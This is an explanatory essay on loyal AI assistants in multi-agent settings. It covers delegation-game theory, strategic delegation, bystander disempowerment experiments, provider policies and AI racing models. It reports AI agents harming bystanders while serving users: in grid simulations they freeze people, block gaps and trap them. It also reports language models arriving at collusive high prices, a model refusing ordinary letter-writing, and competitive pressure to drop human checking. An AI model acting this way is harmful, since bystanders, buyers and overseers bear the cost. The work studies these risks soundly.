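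### Control and cooperation

Users can do badly in a delegation game for two reasons. An agent may fail to serve its user, which Sourbut and colleagues call a problem of *control*. Or the agents may do badly together even though each serves its user well, which they call a problem of *cooperation*. They divide each problem into alignment and capability, which gives four measures, each with a top score of 1.

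| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely an agent's preferences match its user's | How good a result the agent gets, given what the other agents do |
| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match one another's | How far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium |

*Individual alignment* is 1 if the agent and its user rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same order, and 0 if they rank them in opposite orders. *Individual capability* measures where the agent's result falls between the worst and best it could get, given the other agents' behaviour. A score of 0.9 means the agent gets nine-tenths of the way from the worst to the best.

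Sourbut and colleagues measure *collective alignment* by comparing each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's average payoff. The score reaches 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. *Collective capability* is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best achievable average payoff that the agents close.

A loyal and fully competent assistant scores 1 on both measures of control. Those scores don't determine the measures of cooperation, since Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed.

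### Two cars and two roads

Their running example has two self-driving cars that each choose between an autobahn, A, and a beachfront road, B. Route A is worth 6 and route B is worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take A and by 2 if both take B. In the original example, the passengers' preferences differ from the cars', so part of the problem is poor control. To show what loyalty achieves, the version here gives each car exactly the same payoffs as its passenger, Anna or Ben.

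| | Ben's car takes A | Ben's car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's car takes A | Anna 3, Ben 3 | Anna 6, Ben 2 |
| Anna's car takes B | Anna 2, Ben 6 | Anna 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben's car takes A, the autobahn, Anna gets 3 if her car also takes A and 2 if it takes B. If Ben's car takes B, she gets 6 from A and nothing from B. Her car therefore takes A whatever Ben's does, and his takes A for the same reason. Anna and Ben get 3 each, although they would have averaged 4 if their cars had taken different routes.

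On a single trip, Anna and Ben might not both object to the traffic jam, because whoever took the beachfront road instead would get 2 rather than 3. But if they tossed a coin for the autobahn, or took turns on a daily commute, each would get 4 on average, which both would prefer to the jam. Loyal cars make this difficult, because the car assigned to the beachfront road could still gain its passenger 1 by joining the autobahn.

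Even perfect cooperation could not give both passengers the 6 they would like. Each can have an empty autobahn only if the other stays off it, just as each of Cohen's prisoners could leave only if the others stayed. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this to low collective alignment, which they calculate as one-third for these two cars. Making the assistants more loyal can't raise that score, because each assistant adopts its own user's preferences and the conflicts between users remain.

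### How much loyal agents can lose

The cars lose a quarter of the best average, but the loss can be far greater. Sourbut and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that even when two agents have perfect individual alignment and capability, a game in which each has two choices can have only one equilibrium, and that equilibrium can lose almost all the attainable welfare. Their proof uses the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do.

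Suppose that two assistants can each either hold back or push, and that each user's result is scored from 0 to 1. If both hold back, each user gets 0.99. If both push, each gets 0.01. If only one pushes, its user gets 1 and the other user gets 0. Whatever the other assistant does, pushing raises the score of an assistant's own user by 0.01 and lowers the other user's by 0.99. Two loyal assistants therefore both push, and each user ends up with 0.98 less than if both had held back.

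Both users would have preferred 0.99, but incentives made that collective option unavailable. More loyal or more skilful assistants would only be more certain to push.

The payoffs in such games are supposed to include everything the users care about, so kindness can help. If a user valued the other's payoff at even 2% of his own, he would want his assistant to hold back, since 2% of 0.99 is more than 0.01. A loyal assistant would then do so. The car example requires much more goodwill. Anna's car would leave the autobahn to Ben's only if she valued his gain at more than a third of her own. If both passengers were that generous, each would want their car to take whichever road the other's didn't, and the cars would still have to settle which went where.

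Similar goals don't reliably protect users either. In the traveller's dilemma, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a whole-number price from 2 to 100. It pays both owners the lower price, plus 2 for the owner who named it and minus 2 for the other. If both say 100, each gets 100. But claiming 99 against 100 earns 101, and claiming 98 against 99 earns 100, so each owner gains by going just below the other until both say 2, which is the only equilibrium. The two payments never differ by more than 4, so the owners' interests nearly coincide, yet each ends up with 2 instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to show that collective alignment can approach 1 while the share of welfare lost also approaches 1.

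### Which losses loyalty removes

Their main theorem sets a ceiling on what users can lose compared with the best average available to them. Let *M* be the highest average payoff the agents could reach together, *E* the average in the agents' worst equilibrium, and *F* the worst average they might fall to given the mistakes they make. With *n* users,

users' loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*(*E* − *F*) + *r*(1 − CC)(*M* − *E*) + *R*.

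The parts are as follows:

- (4*K*/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) is the loss from disloyalty. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent *i*, *s*ᵢ measures how strong its user's preferences are, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences. If every agent is loyal, this is zero.
- *r*(*E* − *F*) is the loss from incompetence, with *r* converting the agents' units of payoff into the users'. It disappears if every agent always finds its best response. Sourbut and colleagues also show that in some games even small errors can bring the average down from the best conceivable to nearly the worst.
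- *r*(1 − CC)(*M* − *E*) is the loss from poor cooperation, where CC is collective capability. It is the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint result, multiplied by the share of the gap that the agents fail to close.
- *R* covers differences in how the agents weigh their users. An agent can rank everything exactly as its user does and still express those preferences on a larger or smaller scale. When agents trade one user's gain against another's, they may then favour someone whose gain is worth less. *R* can be zero if all the agents use the same scale relative to their users, or if they all have the same preferences.

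If the agents are loyal and competent and share their users' scales, so that *r* is 1 and *R* is 0, the only remaining loss is (1 − CC)(*M* − *E*). For cars that can't coordinate at all, the loss is 4 − 3 = 1, which is what Anna and Ben lose on average. For the two assistants that push, it is 0.98.

The theorem locates the loss better than it explains it. Sourbut and colleagues define collective capability by how much welfare the agents secure, whether through promises, norms, institutions or anything else. Agents with high collective capability therefore lose little almost by definition, and measuring it doesn't show how to increase it.

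They also ran simulations, holding three of the measures at 0.9 and varying the fourth. Each setting was tested on 25 random games with about ten possible outcomes. Users' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Runs with up to a thousand outcomes showed the same pattern, although actual losses fell further below the theorem's ceiling. The simulations used made-up payoffs and small samples, so they check the mathematics but provide little evidence about real assistants.

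Experiments with language models come somewhat closer. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained agents in two-player games where individual and group interests conflict. When each agent learned only to maximise its own objective, greedy behaviour emerged unintentionally. Agents trained with a different method, Advantage Alignment, still pursued their own objectives but sustained cooperation by punishing greedy partners. This suggests that assistants could cooperate better without becoming less loyal, at least where they deal with one another repeatedly. But Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competition between providers could instead drive the assistants people actually use towards aggressive play.

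### Telling an agent to want something else

So far the users have told their agents the truth about what they want. But a user may do better by giving an agent a goal that isn't quite his own, to change how other people's agents behave. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) analysed it in companies, where owners choose what to reward their managers for.

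*Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) sets out Vickers's version. Two firms sell the same product, and the price falls by 1 for every extra unit either sells. Each owner cares only about profit but may tell the manager to maximise profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. Both owners announce their instructions before the managers choose how much to sell. In the table, the price starts at 30 above cost, and "aggressive" means a bonus of 6 per unit.

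| Instructions | Units sold by each firm | Price above cost | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "maximise profit" | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 |
| Only the first firm is aggressive | 14 and 8 | 8 | 112 and 64 |
| Both are aggressive | 12 and 12 | 6 | 72 and 72 |

The first owner gains by ordering aggressive selling, because the rival manager sees that the market will be crowded and cuts back from 10 units to 8. If the rival still sold 10, the order would be a mistake, because the first firm would sell 14 units and earn only 84. Once the first firm is aggressive, the second firm also does better with an aggressive order, earning 72 rather than the 64 it would earn with an honest one. So both owners give the aggressive order, both managers carry it out faithfully, and each firm makes 72 instead of the 100 it could have made.

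Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that, as Michael Katz established in 1991, instructions have no strategic value if rivals can't observe them, because nobody retreats from an order they don't know about. Yet keeping conversations between people and their assistants private doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) find the same fall from 100 to 72, once rescaled to these numbers, in a market where software agents play repeatedly and learn from experience. Each firm misleads its own agent by understating its production costs. The other firm's agent never sees this instruction, but it sees the extra sales and gradually adjusts to them.

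Language models also respond to such orders. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Phelps and Russell in which prompts that assigned a selfish, competitive, cooperative or altruistic role changed how much the models donated and how often they cooperated in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, holds the other agents' play fixed and proves that the most a user can gain by misdescribing his wishes equals the gap between what his agent achieves when he is honest and the best result he could have steered it to. An agent that already takes the best action within its reach leaves no gap, so the user has no reason to mislead it. In the market example, the honest instruction is best if the rival stays at 10 units. The temptation to mislead the agent arises because the rival adjusts. A capable loyal assistant could presumably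 notice this too, and might sell aggressively for its owner's sake without being told to. The owners could then end up with 72 even though they were honest with their agents.

Users do not always end up worse off when they mislead their own agents. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which one player has a best move whatever the other does, and by misreporting to their agent, that player leads both players to a better outcome than honesty would. They also study games in which the players' interests are opposed, such as variants of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each user in these games may be tempted to mislead their agent, but when both do so as well as they can, each gets the same result as if both had been honest.

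### The buyers' side of the market

Both owners would like to undo their aggressive orders, but their customers benefit from those orders. Economists measure buyers' gain as the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. In this market, that gain equals half the square of total units sold, so it rises from 200 when both owners give honest instructions to 288 when both give aggressive ones. The buyers therefore gain 88, while the firms together lose 56.

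If the firms instead formed a cartel and sold 7.5 units each, each would earn 112.5 and the buyers' gain would fall to 112.5. In a delegation game whose only users are the two owners, the cartel would get the maximum score for collective capability, because the calculation leaves out people without an agent, in this case the buyers. With the buyers included, the cartel would be the worst of these arrangements, with a total gain of 337.5, compared with 400 under honest competition and 432 under aggressive competition. Whether loyal agents have removed a valuable option or prevented a conspiracy therefore depends on whose options one counts.

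Buyers can't rely on strategic delegation to help them either. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, finds that it makes firms more competitive when they choose how much to sell, but more like a cartel when they choose prices. An owner who competes on price benefits when the rival raises its price too, so the owner gains by telling the manager to compete less aggressively. Language models may produce a similar result in a different way. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites evidence that models told to maximise long-run returns can arrive at high prices when they compete with one another. The models are then loyal to the sellers and cooperate well, but buyers pay more.

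### How common such games are

Lemma 2 proves that loyal agents can lose nearly everything in some game, but it doesn't show how often real assistants will play a game like that. If each of two users is equally likely to rank the four outcomes of a two-choice game in any order, only about one game in 144 is a prisoner's dilemma, so the problem looks rare by that count.

But users' wishes also conflict in games other than prisoner's dilemmas, and conflict becomes much more common as the number of players grows. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* gives the share of games with one outcome that is every player's favourite. When two players have two choices each, the share is one in four, since the second player's favourite has a one in four chance of matching the first's. With six players, there are 64 outcomes, and the other five players must all share the first's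 favourite, which happens in fewer than one game in a billion.

Neither figure is a forecast, because both count every possible game equally. In practice, people spend much of their time in situations that laws, customs and markets have already shaped, often to remove such dilemmas. Six friends choosing a restaurant may not agree on a favourite, but they can usually find one that nobody minds. Estimating how much users would lose by relying on loyal assistants requires knowing which interactions they will hand over, which the theory takes as given.

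Some evidence also suggests that delegation can help. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments and models of collective-risk dilemmas, in which members of a group must each contribute to avert a loss that would fall on all of them. People who could choose a ready-made agent to play for them tended to do better, and in one model this was the most beneficial arrangement in the long run. These agents followed strategies fixed in advance, unlike an assistant that looks for its user's best response at every step. Part of the benefit may come from that rigidity, because the agents couldn't reduce their contributions halfway through, as a human player might be tempted to do.

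The results above also assume that the agents can't make binding agreements. If the two assistants could sign an enforceable contract to hold back, each user would get 0.99, so a loyal assistant would sign. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) points out that AI agents make it practical to carry out conditional plans on a large scale, such as holding back only as long as the other side does. Sellers in a cartel could use the same ability to keep prices up.

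## What a loyal assistant does to people it does not serve

The buyers who paid the cartel's prices were *bystanders*, people affected by an assistant that serves someone else. Everyone is a bystander to far more assistants than they direct, so these effects could matter more to most people than anything their own assistant does for them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these effects in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In one of their examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms and the best hours, so the manager's week goes smoothly but the rest of the team finds it harder to arrange its own work. The assistant can cause this without intending to or even knowing about it.

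### Measuring how much a person's actions matter

*Empowerment* is a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Formally, it is the *mutual information* between the person's actions and the state of the world some steps later, which means how much one learns about the later state by finding out what the person did:

*E* = *I*(actions over the next *H* steps; state after *H* steps | present state).

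Suppose a woman is in a room with four exits that lead to four different places, and she is equally likely to try each one. The exit she tries determines where she ends up, so her empowerment is 2 bits, the amount of information in the answers to two yes-or-no questions. If someone locks two of the exits, she stays in the room whenever she tries either, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If someone locks all four, it falls to zero.

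Her empowerment is also zero if someone carries her to one of the four places at random, whatever she does. Yang and colleagues prefer empowerment to simpler measures of side effects for this reason. A count of the places she might reach would show no loss, because she could still end up in any of them. But empowerment ignores what the places are worth, so a door to a broom cupboard counts as much as a door to a hospital.

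Some researchers want assistants to maximise their users' empowerment, because the assistant then doesn't have to guess what the user wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares such an assistant to a good parent, who puts a child in a position to make decisions instead of picking the best outcome for the child. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, mainly that the user is equally likely to have any goal, high empowerment over a long period guarantees the user some level of success on average.

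Yang and colleagues apply the same measure to the bystander, the person the assistant ignores. They add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant in the same surroundings. *Bystander disempowerment* is how much lower the total is with the trained assistant.

Their theorem concerns actions that leave the user with more empowerment than the reference assistant would, and the bystander with less. The bystander ends up disempowered if the number of extra such actions the trained assistant takes, multiplied by the smallest loss any of them causes, is greater than anything the bystander could gain from the rest of the assistant's behaviour. For example, ten extra actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits outweigh gains of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere. The theorem is close to simple accounting,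 and it doesn't show how often an assistant would make such trades. But it doesn't require bad intentions, and an assistant that favours its user will do this kind of harm wherever enough of these trades are available.

### The grid experiments

To find out how often that happens, Yang and colleagues simulated 5 by 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, score a point on arrival and receive a new goal elsewhere. Neither learns or changes strategy. The assistant learns by trial and error, and its training rewards it only for what it does for the user.

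The experiment used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and two kinds of trained assistant. One kind maximised the user's empowerment without knowing anyone's goal, while the other inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The reference was an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

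| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, counts as disempowerment under the definition. An assistant whose effect on the bystander was down to chance would therefore disempower the bystander in about half the layouts. Most of the figures are close to half, and the lowest two are well below it. In about seven layouts out of ten, the most able empowerment-maximising assistants left the bystander no worse off than a random assistant did. Harm to bystanders was common in these worlds, but the assistant harmed the bystander in almost every layout only in the 96% case.

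That figure is also the most relevant one, because an assistant that works out what its user wants and pursues it is closer to a loyal assistant than one that merely keeps the user's possibilities broad. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. The other kind of assistant assumes the bystander will move at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for those movements and has less to gain by stopping them.

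More able assistants did not always do more harm. When assistants that maximised empowerment could move any box instead of only those beside them, the rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with many ways to help its user is less likely to get in someone else's way by accident. The same change made no significant difference for assistants that inferred a goal. The choice of objective had a clear effect only for the two more able kinds of assistant, which were better at using the opportunities a layout offered.

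Yang and colleagues also watched what happened in the layouts with the worst losses. Each level of ability produced its own way of blocking the bystander:

- An assistant that could only push moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.
- One that could also pull used boxes from the sides of the grid to make a narrow gap, and stood in the gap until the user headed that way.
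- One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and clearing the corner would not have helped the user.
- One that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

In the corner case, the bystander is trapped from the start and loses nothing compared with having no assistant. The bystander counts as disempowered because the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would eventually have opened the corner. Whether the loyal assistant harms the bystander or only fails to help depends on which comparison is used. People disagree about similar cases outside the grid, such as whether a passer-by has a duty to rescue a stranger.

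The grids leave out most of what protects bystanders in ordinary life. The manager's colleagues can complain, book earlier or go to the manager's boss, while the simulated bystander keeps walking towards a blocked goal. The simulated user also has no concern for anyone else, but many real managers would want their assistant to leave some rooms free. The layouts don't represent everyday situations either, because Yang and colleagues generated them so that the user starts in a spot with few ways out and boxes alongside, which gives the assistant something useful to do.

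The experiments give the bystander no assistant, which is their most important omission for judging wide distribution. If everyone had one, the bystander's assistant might clear the corner or prevent the freezing. It might also freeze the user in return, and if each assistant froze the other's user, neither person could move. The experiments can't show which of these would happen, because only one assistant learns.

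A fall in a bystander's empowerment removes a collective option only if the group needed the action that the bystander can no longer take. When Anna's assistant stops Ben's plough, for example, his empowerment falls but the meadow is safer.

### An assistant that also weighs other people

One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise *joint empowerment*, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight. Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Switching to joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

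With the joint assistant, users reached their goals significantly less often, while bystanders reached theirs more often. But users don't necessarily end up worse off than they would without help. In a layout that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, both people did better with the joint assistant than with one that acted at random, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant.

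Equal weights were a convenient choice, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. The choice matters more as the number of bystanders grows. Suppose an action benefits the user by 1 and harms each bystander by 0.1. An assistant with equal weights refuses once more than ten bystanders are affected. If each bystander counts for a tenth as much as the user, the assistant refuses only when more than a hundred are affected. In a city, an assistant with equal weights would work mostly for strangers, so its user might reasonably doubt that it was worth paying for.

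A much smaller weight on other people's interests can still prevent large losses, as a 2% weight did in the game where two loyal assistants pushed. But a small weight does little when the user's gain and the bystander's loss are about equal, as they often are when two people want the same meeting room. Someone has to decide whose meeting matters more, and a general weight doesn't contain that information.

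To calculate a bystander's empowerment, the assistant also has to know what the bystander can do. That is easy when everyone can move in four directions, but an assistant that books a meeting room knows very little about what other people in the building had planned. Finding out could mean prying into the affairs of people who never agreed to deal with it.

### Whether people would choose such an assistant

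People may approve of considerate machines and still not want to own one. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, *Science*, 2016) reports six online surveys about driverless cars that must choose between killing pedestrians and sacrificing their own passengers. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants generally approved of cars that would minimise the number of deaths and wanted other people to buy them, but for themselves they preferred a car that would protect its passengers at all costs.

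If car buyers act on their own preferences, nearly everyone will own a car that puts its passengers first, even though nearly everyone would like other people's cars not to. Loyal assistants could create the same problem, because each person would like their own assistant to get a meeting room every time and other people's assistants to leave some rooms free.

However, these answers were about hypothetical cars that might sacrifice their owners' lives. An assistant that weighs other people's interests will more often ask its user to accept a slightly worse time slot, which many people already do out of politeness. People might also worry about their reputation if colleagues could tell that their assistant was greedy. But switching assistants is much easier than replacing a car, so even a small advantage could draw users towards the less considerate product.

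Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, expects competition between providers to lead to AI that replaces workers. In a reply to Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, reported by Futurism, he argued that it doesn't matter whether Meta itself directs its AI towards automating work. If everyone has a personal superintelligence, business owners will have one too, and they will choose to automate other people's work if they can. He recalled that OpenAI had once promised to build AI only as a complement to humans. Keeping such a promise would require extremely restrictive usage policies, and customers would move to providers without them. An assistant that replaces employees at a business owner's request is loyal to the owner, who is its user, but not to the employees.

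### What providers say an assistant owes to third parties

Meta's position is the closest to pure loyalty. Meta defines alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". It accepts legal and safety boundaries but wants to restrict people's access to superintelligence only where truly necessary. Third parties are otherwise supposed to rely on their own agents, so the manager's colleagues would each have an assistant trying to book the same rooms.

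OpenAI gives third parties more protection, though the user can waive part of it. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave, in October 2026. Under the new version, a model should be faithful to what people intend, but it should also account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and attend to the circumstances of the people they affect, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. She adds that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

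Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the new version moves the principle of controlling side effects from the highest level of the rulebook to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. At the highest level, the model must now treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. The manager's assistant would presumably try to limit its side effects on bystanders unless the manager told it not to.

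Anthropic leaves more to the model's own judgement. In January 2026 it published a "constitution" for its model Claude, and according to Lawfare, the values in it override any other instructions, whether from a user or from Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude is supposed to weigh instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build products on it, and users, and that Anthropic wants it to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent". The constitution also requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity (Semafor, *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'*, 2026). That rule concerns humanity as a whole, so an individual, such as a colleague who can't find a meeting room, has to rely on Claude's general good character.

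An assistant with Anthropic's rules gives bystanders some protection from a user who doesn't care about them. Meta's approach mostly leaves that protection to the bystanders' own agents. The assistant with Anthropic's rules is also less loyal to its user, because its maker's values can override the user's wishes. The model Zuckerberg criticised for refusing to help with a letter on standardised testing was this kind of assistant. A provider that gives bystanders protection users can't remove will almost certainly disappoint a user sometimes.

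### Common legal standards

Users can leave a provider that protects bystanders if other providers don't, but if the law requires the same protection from all of them, there is no less considerate provider to switch to. Suppose that, in a group of 101 people, a ruthless assistant benefits its user by 2 units more than a considerate one and harms each of the other 100 people by 0.05 units. Each person does better with the ruthless assistant, whatever the others choose. But when everyone chooses it, each person gains 2 units from their own assistant and loses 5 to everybody else's, so a ban on ruthless assistants would leave each of them better off by 3. They could therefore sensibly vote for the ban, even though each would be tempted to break it.

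Lawyers already work under rules of this kind. A lawyer owes a client loyalty but may not knowingly lie to the court, and clients who want a lawyer who will can't legally hire one. This hasn't driven clients away from the profession. The standard is modest, though, because it only bars lawyers from harming the other side in certain ways and doesn't require them to give its interests any weight.

The driverless-car surveys give reason to doubt that people will welcome such rules. Participants disapproved of laws that would force cars to sacrifice their passengers, and their median likelihood of buying a car, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 59 to 21 under those laws. Bonnefon and his co-authors concluded that such a law could lead to more deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of cars that are safer in general. People who refused the regulated car could keep driving an ordinary one.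 People who refused a regulated assistant might instead download a model that someone has altered to ignore the rules. Legal standards would therefore have to apply to what users do with their assistants as well as to what providers sell.

In the grid experiments, assistants that inferred the user's goal caused disempowerment in 96% of layouts when they could freeze the bystander, and in 58% when they could move any box but not freeze anyone. The two groups worked in different layouts, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a ban on freezing, the worst behaviour, would help a great deal and still leave many bystanders worse off. Freezing someone is easy to define and prove. A law against standing in a gap for too long would be harder to write, and one against leaving a stranger's corner blocked would be harder still.

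Liability is another possibility, and it wouldn't make the assistant less loyal. If a user has to pay for the losses his assistant causes, the assistant will avoid those losses for his sake, as it would any other expense. Courts then determine how much weight the assistant gives other people, case by case, through the damages they award. This works best when one person suffers a large loss and can tell who caused it. In the example with the ruthless assistants, each person loses 5 in total but only 0.05 to any one neighbour, which is too little to sue over.

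## Races between people who all have loyal assistants

People who compete for customers or jobs have more to lose from having a slower assistant than colleagues who compete for a meeting room, who can usually make do with a worse one. The easiest way to speed up an assistant is often to stop checking its work. Suppose two translators each have a loyal AI that drafts a translation in a minute, and each spends an hour reading the draft before sending it. If one stops reading, she can deliver almost at once and take many of the other's clients, so he stops reading too. They then have the same share of the work as before, but neither checks the translations.

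This is a *race*, a competition in which each side gives up something it values, such as safety, time or human oversight, because its rivals do. The incentives are those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each translator still has the individual option of reading every draft and losing clients, but these incentives remove the collective option in which both read every draft and keep their clients. Races mainly threaten the collective options of going slower and keeping people in charge of decisions.

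### How much safety a racing team gives up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first very powerful AI, though they note that the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
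- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures *enmity*. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

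Ability mostly decides the race when *µ* is high, but a team gains a lot by cutting corners when *µ* is low. The disaster could be any harm that precautions would have prevented, so the model doesn't require a disloyal AI. In the model, every team already does what is best for itself, so giving each one a loyal adviser would not change the result.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain, *εse*/*µ*, equals the cost, *ε*/*n*. This gives

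*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team chose complete safety, the other could cut its own safety to 0.8, win 68% of the time and raise its expected payoff to about 0.54. The first team would then cut its safety too, and the cuts would continue until both teams were back at 0.5.

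The table gives the risk of disaster for *µ* = 1, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for different states of knowledge.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in this model because each team is less likely to win, and so loses less by making its own victory dangerous. The risk falls when there is less enmity between teams, because losing to a rival matters less. If everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, but it is only as cautious as its lead allows. With enmity *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3 over the second team, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk is 70%. If each team knows only its own capability,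 the weaker ones take more risks to compensate.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If ability matters much more, say *µ* = 5, and each team knows only its own capability, then at an enmity of 0.5 the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. It falls because the best of five teams is more likely to be good enough to win without cutting corners.

In the model, *n* is the number of teams building AI, which doesn't necessarily rise when more people get an assistant. Three companies could host loyal assistants for the whole world, and *n* would still be three. Wide distribution might make their race safer if each company believed that whoever won would give everyone a loyal AI. Losing would then be less bad, so enmity would be lower. With five teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.2 reduces the risk from 80% to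 zero. But if assistants became good enough for many users to build powerful AI themselves, *n* would rise, and in most versions of the model the risk would rise too.

### Why AI companies find it hard to slow down

The people who build AI describe their own situation similarly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says society "may need the option to buy time" as AI begins to automate AI research. It says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone together. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw the same pressure as a reason not to pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

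Zuckerberg concedes in Meta's August essay that the pressure will grow. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, any lab that doesn't let its AI devote substantial computing power to improving itself will fall behind. He supposes that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. If so, a system with 1% of the world's computing power could produce slightly more intelligence than everybody using the other 99% combined.

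Zuckerberg argues that companies committed to individual users should together build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while leaving a significant majority for people's own goals. But how much they need depends on their rivals. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and gives 40 to self-improvement, while a rival with 60 units gives all of them. To match the rival, the first lab has to give 60 units to self-improvement, which leaves its users a minority, or grow to more than 120 units so that they keep a majority. Zuckerberg also writes that a self-improving AI is by definition advancing its own goals, so the computing power it directs wouldn't be serving any user loyally.

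He thinks taking more time could make AI safer if American labs led by more than a few months, as the model predicts for a team well ahead of its rivals. Without that lead, he opposes even a month's delay.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

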